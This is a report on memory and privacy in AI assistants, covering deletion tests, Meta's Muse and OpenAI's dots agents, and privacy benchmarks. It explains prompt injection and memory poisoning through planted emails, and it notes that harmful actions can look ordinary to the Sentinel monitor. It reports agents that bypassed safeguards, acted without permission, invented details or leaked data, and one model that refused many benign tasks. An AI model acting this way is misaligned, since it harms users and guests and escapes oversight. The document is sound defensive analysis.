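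After the chats with pasted text, the figures were 28.3% for ChatGPT, 17.8% for Replika, 7.9% for Gemini, 5.0% for Claude and 1.9% for Copilot. Copilot's rate fell from 23.8% to 1.9%, which is odd because the researchers had deleted the information in the same way. The test used only two invented people, and such swings make the exact percentages unreliable, though ChatGPT's rate was similar both times.

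These results don't prove that OpenAI keeps deleted memories for good, because two days may have been too short a wait. The company warns that deletion takes time to spread through its systems, and it allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT remembered from past chats when a user turns that feature off.

Another possible explanation is that dreaming had already written about the invented person in ChatGPT's memory summary, and that this account outlasted the material it came from. For ChatGPT, the researchers describe deleting all the chats and saved notes, but they don't mention deleting the summary, which OpenAI was extending to free accounts at about that time. Repeating the test after 31 days, with the summary deleted as well, would show whether the information is really removed.

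A delay still matters to some users, such as someone who shares an account and may delete a conversation to keep the other person from learning about it. They need it gone that evening. Jarin and colleagues also point to users' reports that information survived deletion and that ChatGPT had memories that weren't on the visible list. They cite a Reddit post and *Relational gains, privacy strains*, a study of ChatGPT users by Chen, Molina and colleagues at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction.

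### Whether users can find and understand the controls

Controls that work are of little use if people can't find them. Xu and colleagues watched 15 people try to keep something they disclosed out of an assistant's memory. All of them used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an AI system to forget something. The researchers built their own chat program with conventional memory settings and gave each participant a fictional situation similar to the one they had experienced.

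Only three of the 15 found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget, delete or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation. The remaining three tried other things in the chat or did nothing the researchers could classify.

Even participants who found the controls weren't sure what the controls had done. One deleted both the conversation and the memories to "cover my bases" but still didn't know whether the AI could use the content. Another asked the assistant to forget something and then tested whether it could still recall it. Given what Jarin and colleagues found, this test is sensible but not conclusive, because another prompt can reveal a detail that a specific question did not.

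The program wasn't ChatGPT, and regular ChatGPT users may know its menus better. Still, it is natural to ask a conversational assistant to forget something, so designers should make sure the request does what people expect. The assistant could answer by listing what it deleted and which chats still contain the information.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed 146 people about 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI system to forget something. Some had realised only afterwards that the system had stored what they said. Others had shared more than they intended while upset, drunk or short of sleep. The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories, which include familiar ones such as health and money, but also negative feelings about oneself and conflicts with friends or colleagues. The survey covered only people who had wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common the wish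 is.

The researchers propose a system, FENCE, that lets users choose in advance which of the 15 categories to protect. When a conversation touches on a protected category, the assistant can use the information for the current answer, but the conversation isn't saved to long-term memory unless the user overrides the rule.

The same 15 people tried both versions of the program, and 12 found FENCE's memory easier to understand. They also rated it more usable and trustworthy on average, although it didn't clearly reduce mental effort. They used it for less than an hour, so the study can't show whether they would tire of correcting its mistakes.

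There would be a fair number of those. In a separate test on 1,300 messages, the model that FENCE uses found 82% of the categories that human reviewers had assigned, and 68% of the categories it assigned were correct. Stronger models found more of the reviewers' categories but were no more precise. One participant objected that FENCE excludes a whole conversation because of one remark, which would be a poor outcome for a chat that had run for months.

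Category rules are particularly awkward for facts about friends. If the host protects health information, FENCE should keep the guest's peanut allergy out of memory with all other medical facts. The guest gains some privacy, but the assistant can't warn the host about the satay. One participant noticed that people may read a label such as "personal identifying information" as covering only themselves. Separate rules for the user's health and other people's health would help, as would an exception for facts that keep a guest safe.

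### What the user said and what the system concluded

Some memories repeat what the user said, such as "I'm vegetarian." Others are inferences the system made, perhaps from several remarks. If someone has asked for five recipes without meat, the system might infer that they are vegetarian, but the recipes may have been for a guest.

In OpenAI's sample plan for the trip to Singapore, ChatGPT advises the user to avoid crowded food halls on the first night because "you dislike cramped solo seating". The user may have said exactly that, or may have complained once about a bad table, and the answer looks the same in either case.

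Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that it takes a user seconds to spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, whereas a wrong assumption is the hardest kind of error to see and can shape every later answer. The user doesn't know to look for a conclusion they never expressed, and the summary may omit it. The conclusion may also rest on many chats, so deleting one leaves the rest of the evidence in place. If the user corrects the summary but keeps the chats, the background process could reach the same conclusion again unless it gives the correction more weight.

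Some inferences are also hard to recognise because they look like routine updating. When ChatGPT changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", it assumes that the trip took place, which the end of July doesn't show. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update replaces an outdated note with a false one. The same change could turn "will return the book on Saturday" into "returned the book" when the host forgot to return it, and the assistant would then have no reason to remind the host.

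Correcting an inference can require the user to reveal more. Suppose the host has asked several times for dishes without pork or wine, and ChatGPT concludes that the host is Muslim. The host can reply "I'm not", which doesn't explain the requests, or "I'm not, but one of my guests is". The second reply is better at preventing ChatGPT from repeating the mistake, but it also tells the company the guest's religion, which the host had so far left out.

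OpenAI could make inferences easier to correct by marking them as such. A memory might read "You said on 4 March that you are vegetarian" or "Probably vegetarian, based on five requests for recipes". The user could then reject the second without working out where it came from. ChatGPT's list of sources helps with this, but it appears only after a memory has influenced an answer.

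## Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots: always-on assistants with access to email and calendar

Muse and dots combine a memory like ChatGPT's with access to a person's email and calendar, and they can send messages and buy things. If either gets a guest's allergy wrong, it can send the mistake to the caterer before the host sees it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised that everyone's agent will work "24/7 on your behalf to improve your relationships", among other things (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). According to a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November, and about a quarter of those who had set up an account returned each day.

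### How Muse would handle the dinner

Meta doesn't list the steps behind its advertised example of a dinner party, but for the host's dinner they would go roughly like this:

1. The host connects an email account and a calendar, and chooses whether Muse may only read the mail or also send from the account.
2. Muse picks up the peanut allergy from a chat with the host or from one of the guest's old emails. Meta says it can act on details that a person mentioned only once.
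3. It stores the allergy on a computer in Meta's cloud, together with the host's other data and log-ins.
4. It suggests a menu without peanuts, pork or wine.
5. It writes the invitations and asks the host before emailing them.
6. If the host wants a caterer, it fills in the order form, asks again and pays.

Information about the guest's allergy reaches Meta's cloud before the host has approved any message or purchase. The approvals in steps 5 and 6 control what Muse sends out, but not what it collects. The host's decision to connect the mailbox therefore matters most for the guests' privacy, and the host may make it weeks before thinking about a dinner.

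The host also has to check who will read each message. "No peanuts, because Anna is allergic" is useful to a caterer, but emailing it to all six guests reveals Anna's allergy to the other five.

Muse needs only permission to read for most of these steps. It could find the allergy, plan the menu and write the invitations, which the host could then paste into an email. Sending the invitations this way takes the host a few minutes and prevents Muse from sending a wrong message from the host's account.

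### Muse's safeguards

Each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that software keeps separate from others on the same hardware. The machine holds the agent, its browser and the person's data. This separation should prevent one person's Muse from looking up another person's guests, but it doesn't prevent Muse from making mistakes with its own user's data.

A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. Muse can't send anything to the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. The separation is useful because Muse reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. If an email or page misleads Muse, Sentinel can still block Muse's next action.

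Users can grant permission to read and permission to write separately, and they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, the host could let Muse order from one caterer until Saturday. Even when it has permission, Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Muse can use passwords and payment cards without seeing them. *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how the payment service Link gives Muse a card number that works only once, so a caterer, for example, never receives the real number.

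An audit trail lists everything Muse has done and plans to do. The planned actions are probably more useful, since a user hosting an event can still cancel an invitation that hasn't gone out. Guests can't see the list, even when it concerns them.

The user can also tell Muse to forget specific things. But if Muse learned about the allergy from an email, it could presumably learn about it again from that email, much as ChatGPT can recreate a memory from a chat the user didn't delete.

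Meta says that Muse doesn't share conversations, or data on the virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems, and that people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Axios reports that Meta can use people's queries unless they opt out, so a host who doesn't may also contribute facts about the guests.

### What Meta can still read

The virtual machine runs on Meta's own infrastructure. Meta promised a Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access the current version. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that until the confidential version ships, the advertising promise is a policy rather than something the system technically enforces.

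Meta may keep its promise, but users have to trust the company to do so, and some have reasons not to. Meta settled a US Federal Trade Commission case about deceptive privacy practices in 2011 and paid the agency a $5 billion penalty in 2019 (Gear Live, 2026).

SiliconANGLE adds that the confidential version would run in a trusted execution environment, hardware that hides data even from the company operating the computer. As of early December 2026, Meta doesn't appear to have released this version.

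It would help the guests as well as the host, because Meta could no longer read the information Muse stores about them. But some of it would still leave the machine whenever Muse sent an invitation or placed an order, and the guests wouldn't know what Muse had stored.

The information may reach someone the host never thought about. Pearl (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* that Meta tested passing some tasks to contractors who make phone calls. A contractor who called the caterer about Saturday would need to know that one guest can't eat peanuts, and might also learn her name.

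### Approving by reflex

People who get many approval requests may start to accept them without reading them. Meta executives told Axios they were aware of this, which is why Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% alone doesn't show that users were careless. To measure carelessness, we would need to know what share of the bad requests they approved.

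Someone planning a dinner could easily form the same habit of approving requests without looking. If Muse makes 20 requests in a week and one contains a mistake, a host who approves them all will be right 95% of the time, which doesn't feel reckless. If Muse asked less often, the host could concentrate better on each request, but Muse would then do more things that the host never sees.

Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a Facebook Marketplace seller whose Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup. The seller hadn't realised that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority the seller had already given it. The second problem may be harder to fix because every safeguard would have worked as Meta intended.

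Approval also works poorly against omissions. The request "Order six chicken satay for Saturday?" contains nothing false, and a busy host may not notice that it should have mentioned peanuts. A better request would include the facts the order depends on, such as "Anna can't eat peanuts, but this dish contains them." Muse can write this only if it has remembered the allergy and connected it to the dish.

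### Emails that contain instructions for the assistant

Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or invitation that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its user's requests and other people's emails as text, and can't always tell which to follow.

Muse can't avoid the problem by ignoring other people's emails, which mention the allergies and promises that the host wants it to find. Someone could reply about Saturday's dinner and add a line asking the assistant to forward the guest list. If Muse followed that instruction, Sentinel might block the message or ask the host. But Muse would also send a guest list to a new caterer's unfamiliar address, so the harmful action may look ordinary.

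Planted text could also do harm later by changing what the assistant remembers. Suppose a false message claims that a guest's peanut allergy has cleared up. Updating Muse's memory sends nothing off the machine, so Sentinel may have nothing to check. Weeks later, an order for peanut satay would look like any other. Jarin and colleagues found a harmless version of this when assistants stored details from pasted text that merely contained the word "remember". As a partial defence, the assistant could ask the host before it deletes or weakens a fact about someone's safety, and the host could check with the guest.

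In ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), Patrick Wardle, an Apple security specialist, warned that the access Muse needs could let attackers or malicious software on a computer "invisibly hijack" the user's digital life, and advised people not to install it. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, said he wouldn't trust Meta with so much personal information.

Zuckerberg had pointed to the secure store that keeps passwords and card numbers hidden from Muse, and to the coming confidential version. The confidential version would partly address Jarrow's concern. But someone who controls Muse could misuse the host's email account without learning its password, so the secure store doesn't address Wardle's.

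Neither measure gives the guests any control. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, objects that Muse can build a memory of friends, family and contacts who cannot opt out.

### What went wrong in testing and after the launch

Meta's employees were already posting mixed reviews of Muse internally when it came out, Paul reported for Reuters in launch week. One employee had found it so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon. Another reported that an agent had bypassed its safeguards and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party.

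Engineers also found flaws in the separation between virtual machines. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. According to an internal post, work to strengthen the system began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". An anonymous source at Meta called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers expected a massive data breach. Meta told Koebler it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

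Finding serious bugs before launch partly shows that testing works, and Koebler notes that such a rush isn't unusual for a major product. Meta also offers $300,000 to anyone who finds another way out of the virtual machine. Still, Meta advertised the separation more prominently than any other safeguard, and guests whose details are stored in several friends' assistants depend on it without knowing.

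Meta strengthened its safety warning for Muse after another vulnerability was found (Reuters, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, 2026). In October, it suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats because researchers had been able to read 6,800 shared conversations (Washenko, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, 2026).

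The November Reuters investigation is the most informative about reminders. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. In one, an employee said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She hadn't knowingly given Muse access to other apps and called it "an extreme privacy violation".

An assistant for commitments should remind a user to reply to her sister, and the reminder may well have been correct. The user objected to how Muse knew about the message. Her sister had even less say in Muse's access to it, since she had used an encrypted service and probably didn't expect the text to reach an assistant run by another company.

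A colleague discovered that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones, which often contain the text of new messages. Paul then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to reproduce this. When testers asked Muse for Signal messages, it read them through notifications on Android, and through screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

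Meta replied that people have to grant these permissions themselves. A spokesperson added that notification access is an ordinary Android option, that Mac users have to confirm screen access twice, and that employees test different versions from the public (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*). But the replication suggests that the problem wasn't limited to employees. The permissions were also much broader than they looked. A user could leave Signal off Muse's list of connected apps and still let Muse read Signal messages through notifications. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over what agents can use.

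In other posts, one employee said that Muse had told him his balances at two banks, to the cent, while he was discussing fishing weather, although he had never shared a bank account with it. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee said Muse had offered to message a seller about a coffee table in a conversation that wasn't theirs. A third said that Muse had booked a non-refundable holiday rental without permission.

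Meta said that the model had made up the information in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, and that it had fixed these errors. Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances were invented or belonged to someone else. Either would be a problem for a host. If Muse mixed up accounts, a stranger could learn about the guest's bereavement. If it invented the balances, it could also invent a promise or an allergy, which would be easy to believe if the details were exact.

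An employee on the team behind Muse thought the cause was built-in prompts, which told the agent to engage users between sessions. The agent seemed to make things up in response. That instruction is close to the opposite of Horvitz's rule for when to interrupt. An assistant told to start a conversation has to find something to say even when the host has forgotten nothing.

Meta warns new users that Muse can make mistakes, and its terms hold users responsible for what Muse does. If Muse ordered satay for the allergic guest, the host would be responsible under those terms.

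### Dots compared with Muse

OpenAI introduced dots more cautiously than Meta introduced Muse. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, reports that OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans, while Meta launched Muse for a mass audience. Each user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot then works on its own computer in the cloud and contacts the user when it needs attention.

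On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including in Europe. The plan costs $20 a month, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*. Unlike Muse, dots have no widely advertised free version.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults, starting in the United States; not yet in Europe | Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus and higher plans worldwide |
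| Price | Free, or $20 or $100 a month for heavier use | From $20 a month |
| Where it works | Connected accounts and a browser in Meta's cloud; also notifications on Android and the screen on a Mac, if permitted | Connected apps and websites, from a computer in OpenAI's cloud |
| Buying | Asks first, then pays with a single-use card number | Asks about each purchase (in the United States) |
| Checking its work | A list of past and planned actions | A view of current tasks, which the user can stop or redirect |

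OpenAI also requires approval before a dot logs in to a website with a saved password. According to oaoage's *dots* (2026), users can view and delete a dot's tasks. These controls resemble Muse's, and people could just as easily approve a dot's requests without thinking.

*OpenAI Dots* (Schock, 2026) lists following up on commitments among the things dots do, along with spotting calendar clashes, drafting messages and sending a daily summary. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives five everyday examples, and only one is mainly about obligations to other people. In it, a dot notices a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. The others concern an internet bill, a price drop on a television, an apartment search and a side business.

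Early reviewers liked what dots noticed. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) writes that she had been sceptical of such assistants, but that after a very quick setup, dots gave her observations that "honestly amazed" her. M.G. Siegler has tested both Muse and dots. The useful prompts he describes in *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) include a reminder to reply by a deadline stated in a message, and a set of related emails that would have taken many minutes to find. He thinks both assistants mostly avoid being annoying or "creepy".

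We learn less from these reviews about what the assistants miss. A reviewer sees every prompt that arrives, but may never learn about a promise the assistant overlooked, especially if the reviewer forgot it too. A fair test would have people write down their commitments for a month without showing the assistant the list, then count how many it raised in time.

The examples also tend to be commitments with a written date. A message that asks for an answer by Friday is much easier to find than the host's plan to ring a bereaved friend every couple of weeks. Because dots build on ChatGPT's memory, they may repeat its errors, such as recording a planned event as if it had happened.

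A planned feature could reduce how much of a user's email a dot needs to access. Ortiz reports that each dot will get its own email address, so users can forward it a particular thread. A host could then send it the six replies to the invitation without giving it access to the rest of the mailbox. The dot would miss the old email about the book but have most of what it needs to plan the meal.

### Instinct, Duet, Google and Apple

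Siegler credits Instinct, a start-up's assistant, with helping to begin the current wave. It messages new users first, which helps people who don't know what to ask for. A start-up lacks Google's or Apple's long record of handling private data, so its users have to take more on trust when they connect their email.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude Duet, has been available as a research preview since 21 October. Faisal reports that it hadn't reached European consumers by early December.

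Google already has many people's email and calendars. Siegler is surprised that Google didn't build something like Muse first, because its users wouldn't need to give their data to another company. Google's Gemini Spark can carry out tasks, but *4 major reasons you won't catch me using Meta's Muse* (Grush, 2026) describes it as tied mostly to Google's own services, with less control over other apps than Muse has. This would make it less useful for a host whose friends write on WhatsApp, but it also gives the assistant fewer places to make mistakes.

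Apple has a similar advantage because the iPhone already holds people's messages, contacts and calendars. In September, Fried wrote that Apple's AI wasn't really at the agent stage, but that a revamped Siri would compete with the others.

In choosing an assistant, the host is partly choosing which company learns more about the guest. Google or Apple may already hold the guest's email, and the assistant lets them analyse it in a new way. With Muse, dots, Instinct or Duet, the host may be giving the email to a company that didn't have it. For the guest, this is usually a bigger change, though she might not welcome the new analysis by Google or Apple either.

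### How the assistants make money

Dots are part of a paid ChatGPT subscription. Muse also has paid subscriptions, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of people. The free tier allows up to 100 million tokens a week, or roughly 400 million characters by SiliconANGLE's estimate.

Meta therefore needs another way to earn money from most users. Muse has no advertising, but Wang said Meta was exploring commerce as a source of revenue. The most obvious form would be to take a share of each purchase Muse makes.

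This could affect advice even if Meta keeps every promise about advertising. Suppose Meta earned 5% of each sale and the host asked Muse what to do for the guest who lost her father. A $60 bouquet would earn Meta $3, while a phone call would earn it nothing. The bouquet might be a good idea, but the guest would probably value the call more.

Commissions could also lead to more interruptions. In Horvitz's formula, B is the benefit of a needed reminder, C is the cost of a needless one, and p is the probability that the user needs it. Now let m be what the company expects to earn from the average prompt, measured in the same units. If the company counted its own income equally with the user's interests, it would want the assistant to speak when

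pB − (1 − p)C + m > 0,

which gives

p > (C − m) / (B + C).

With B at 9 and C at 3, the threshold is 0.25 without a commission. A commission (m) of 1 lowers it to about 0.17. A commission of 3 lowers it to zero, so the assistant would suggest a present whether or not the host needed the suggestion.

There is no evidence that Meta does this, and constant suggestions to buy things might drive users away. The pressure would more likely show up in small ways. A birthday reminder might include three gift suggestions, or a request for a simple menu might bring an offer from a caterer. Meta earns nothing when the host cooks, even if the host knows best how to keep peanuts away from the food.

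Ma reports that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site, so Muse may steer people toward shops that do, even if it earns no commission. If it does earn commissions, it might also favour the shops that pay the most. This may only mean a slightly worse candle when Muse chooses a present, but when it chooses a caterer for the allergic guest, the one that pays the highest commission may not be the most careful with nuts.

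A subscription creates a weaker version of the same conflict. OpenAI earns the same monthly fee whether the host sends flowers or calls, so it has one less reason to favor the flowers. But the host will keep paying only if the assistant seems useful, and frequent prompts are an easy way to make it seem so. OpenAI could also start earning money from the purchases that dots make.

A company that takes commissions could limit the damage by disclosing the commission next to each suggestion and by letting users turn off purchase offers but keep reminders. It could also judge the assistant by whether users were glad, a week later, to have received a prompt, not by whether they bought something. Hosts can protect themselves by asking narrower questions, such as "What has she told me about her father?" instead of "What should I get her?", because these give the assistant less opportunity to sell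 something.

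## Tests of whether an assistant knows what to keep to itself

An assistant planning a dinner for six guests has to consider one guest's peanut allergy when it plans the menu, but leave the allergy out of the invitation to the whole group. While Jarin and colleagues audited what assistants store and delete, other researchers test what assistants repeat and to whom. Most of them use contextual integrity as the standard, so they judge whether each fact is appropriate for its recipient.

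### CIMemories: ten invented people and their secrets

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), built at Meta, tests whether assistants with long memories know what to keep to themselves. It uses ten invented people. An AI model generated about 147 facts for each, on topics such as health, money, housing and relationships. The facts follow from events in the person's life, such as a divorce or a promotion.

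Each invented person has about 46 messages to send, such as a loan application to a bank or an account of recent changes to a close friend. On average, a message needs about 7 of the facts, and 84 would be out of place in it. The researchers didn't score the remaining 56 or so, because the right answer was unclear.

The model under test receives all the facts at once, in the format ChatGPT uses for its memories, and writes the message. A second model then lists the facts that the message states in full, so hints don't count as leaks.

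The researchers report two scores:

- Completeness is the share of the needed facts that a message includes, averaged over all the messages.
- Violation is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a message where they are out of place. In the main results, the model writes each message five times, and a single slip is enough.

The dinner might look like this in the same format:

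| Fact in memory | Order to the caterer | Invitation to all six guests |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 7 pm, six guests | Needed | Needed |
| Anna can't eat peanuts | Needed | Out of place |
| One guest avoids pork and wine | Needed | Out of place |
| One guest's father died last month | Out of place | Out of place |
| The host has a guest's book | Out of place | Unclear, so not scored |

Suppose the assistant tells the caterer about the time and the peanuts but forgets the pork and wine, so the order includes two of the three facts it needs. In the invitation, the assistant gives the time, the one fact needed there, but adds that there will be no satay because of Anna's allergy. Completeness is the average of 67% and 100%, or about 83%. Four facts should be left out of at least one message, and the assistant has revealed one of them, so violation is 25%. If it rewrites the invitation and asks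 everyone to be gentle with the guest who lost her father, violation rises to 50%.

A model that reveals everything gets full marks for completeness and the worst possible score for violation, and a model that reveals nothing gets the reverse. The models tested in 2025 were a long way from doing well on both:

| Model | Violation (five tries) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
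| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out the most.

The models often chose the right topic but included too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed but also revealed 14% of the financial facts it should have kept private. In stranger mistakes, one message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus, and another, to a landlord about a lease, disclosed that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

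Leaks also build up. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld after one task, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. With five tries at each message, the figure reached 25.1%. The score counts every fact leaked so far, so it can only rise, and 25.1% doesn't mean that a quarter of the messages contained a leak. Counting this way is reasonable because the recipient can't unlearn a fact.

The longer people use an assistant, the more likely it is to reveal something it should keep to itself. If an assistant has a chance p of revealing a given fact in each message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and one message a week, that chance is 41% after a year.

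Mireshghallah and colleagues also varied the number of out-of-place facts in memory while keeping the needed facts the same. GPT-5 leaked more as the memory grew, but its messages did not become more complete. This is another reason to keep the host's record short.

### From ConfAIde to the models of 2026

Two earlier tests led to CIMemories. ConfAIde (2023) used short written scenarios, usually with one secret to protect, and GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) had models use tools for tasks such as sending an email. While carrying out an instruction, models often disclosed information even when they could explain why doing so would be wrong.

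In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on CIMemories and PrivacyLens. On CIMemories, GPT-5.5 had a violation rate of 2.6% and a completeness of 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 16.7% and 60%. On PrivacyLens, GPT-5.5 leaked information in 40% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51%.

The low figure for GPT-5.5 probably makes it look better than it is. Meta hadn't released its labels of which facts belong in which message, so Tamber and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to produce new ones, and the test then measured GPT-5.5 against its own labels. Some were odd, such as one marking sobriety as something an employee needed to mention when explaining a change in productivity. The PrivacyLens figures probably make models look worse than they are, because its labels sometimes mark as secret what the recipient asked for, such as the dates when a patient could visit a fertility clinic.

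An assistant with access to email and a calendar has more opportunities to leak information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and other services. The table shows four of the agents, each a model combined with software that lets it use tools.

| Agent | Completed the task | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
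|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google's ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers worded the requests to tempt agents into sharing too much, for example by asking for a complete and self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another OpenAI model had already leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative: nearly all of them completed the tasks, so a buyer can judge almost nothing about an assistant's discretion from its competence.

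The agents were better at protecting information that looks like a secret. On average, they leaked 17% of the credit card details they should have withheld, but 85% of the personal preferences. They were also relatively careful with medical conditions. An assistant might therefore protect Anna's allergy but treat a guest's "no pork, no wine" as a matter of taste, although it suggests the guest's religion. Calendars were the worst source of leaks and WhatsApp the worst destination, and a host's assistant would probably use both.

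*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) used everyday requests and found a similar spread. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81% of 117 scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 97% and leaked in 98%. These scenarios were also chosen to be difficult.

In one run, a user asked Opus to check a to-do list and message Nora "with the remaining", and Opus sent her all 12 items, including ones about the vet and the dry-cleaner. Four of these counted as leaks under the test's scoring. But the user had asked for the remaining items, and some people would want an assistant to do as they say.

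A message can also be inappropriate because of its style. Someone who has told the assistant to put a joke in every message wouldn't want one in a condolence note. *BenchPreS* tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to other people when those preferences don't fit. Models that followed preferences more closely were also more likely to misapply them.

### What the remedies cost in usefulness

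Researchers have tried giving models better instructions, training them on such cases, and controlling which facts they receive or send. The table shows how often messages leaked something and how often they left out something necessary, before and after each remedy.

| Remedy | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 (Tamber and colleagues) | 34.1% → 22.8% | 10.8% → 16.5% |
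| Privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 (Tamber and colleagues) | 23.3% → 14.5% | 18.3% → 17.5% |
| Naming the recipient and the norms first, three models (Goel and Gurevych) | 51.7% → 16.2% | 36.8% → 13.7% |
| A second model that censors drafts, same three models (Goel and Gurevych) | 37.7% → 10.2% | 36.7% → 77.5% |
| Training on people's judgements, a small Nemotron model (Tamber and colleagues) | 56.1% → 28.6% | 53.4% → 51.2% |

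The two rows from Goel and Gurevych start from different leak rates because the first excludes tasks that the model refused.

Telling a model to be careful can simply make it write less. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share only the minimum, it leaked less, but its answers were also less complete. Reasoning before answering worked better. When they compared two versions of a Qwen3 model, the one that reasoned first leaked less and its answers were almost as complete.

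Before models wrote anything, Goel and Gurevych had them list the recipient and the norms for what that recipient should see. This reduced both leaks and omissions. Part of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, which had refused 42% of the tasks without the extra instructions. A simpler instruction to read only what the task required did nearly as well, cutting leaks to 19.0%, so it's unclear how much the reasoning about norms contributed.

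Training a model to keep information private requires a good definition of a leak. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues trained models to reason about what to disclose. Their method rewards a model for including text from one list and penalises it for including text from another. Tamber and colleagues found that the two lists contradicted each other in 5% of cases, including a hotel booking where "250 attendees" appeared on both. A model can also escape the penalty by paraphrasing a secret.

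Tamber and colleagues had people note what real AI messages leaked or omitted, then gave these notes to the model that scored new answers during training. This training halved the Nemotron model's leaks without increasing its omissions. When the scoring model had learned only about leaks, leaks fell about as much, but omissions rose to 62.4%.

*It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. Training can also make a model less discreet. In an example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model trained to be more helpful brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Companies should therefore retest an assistant's discretion after an update, even one unrelated to privacy.

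The remaining remedy is to give the model only the facts that a task needs. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design, filters the user's data before the assistant receives it, and *Authorization Before Context* (2026) similarly restricts the data according to the audience. The model would receive only the date, time and addresses to write the invitation, so it couldn't reveal Anna's allergy even if a malicious email contained instructions to do so.

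Something has to choose which facts the model sees, and it can choose badly. The censoring model in the table had no information about the task, so it deleted necessary items along with private ones. It worked on finished drafts, but a filter on memory could make the same mistake. If the filter withheld Anna's allergy from the model planning the menu, she could end up in hospital.

Tamber and colleagues call a message clean if it neither leaks nor omits anything, so both failures count equally. For the allergy, an omission is far worse than a leak. For the bereavement it's probably the other way round, since the caterer can cook a good dinner without knowing about it.

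### Discretion towards the user

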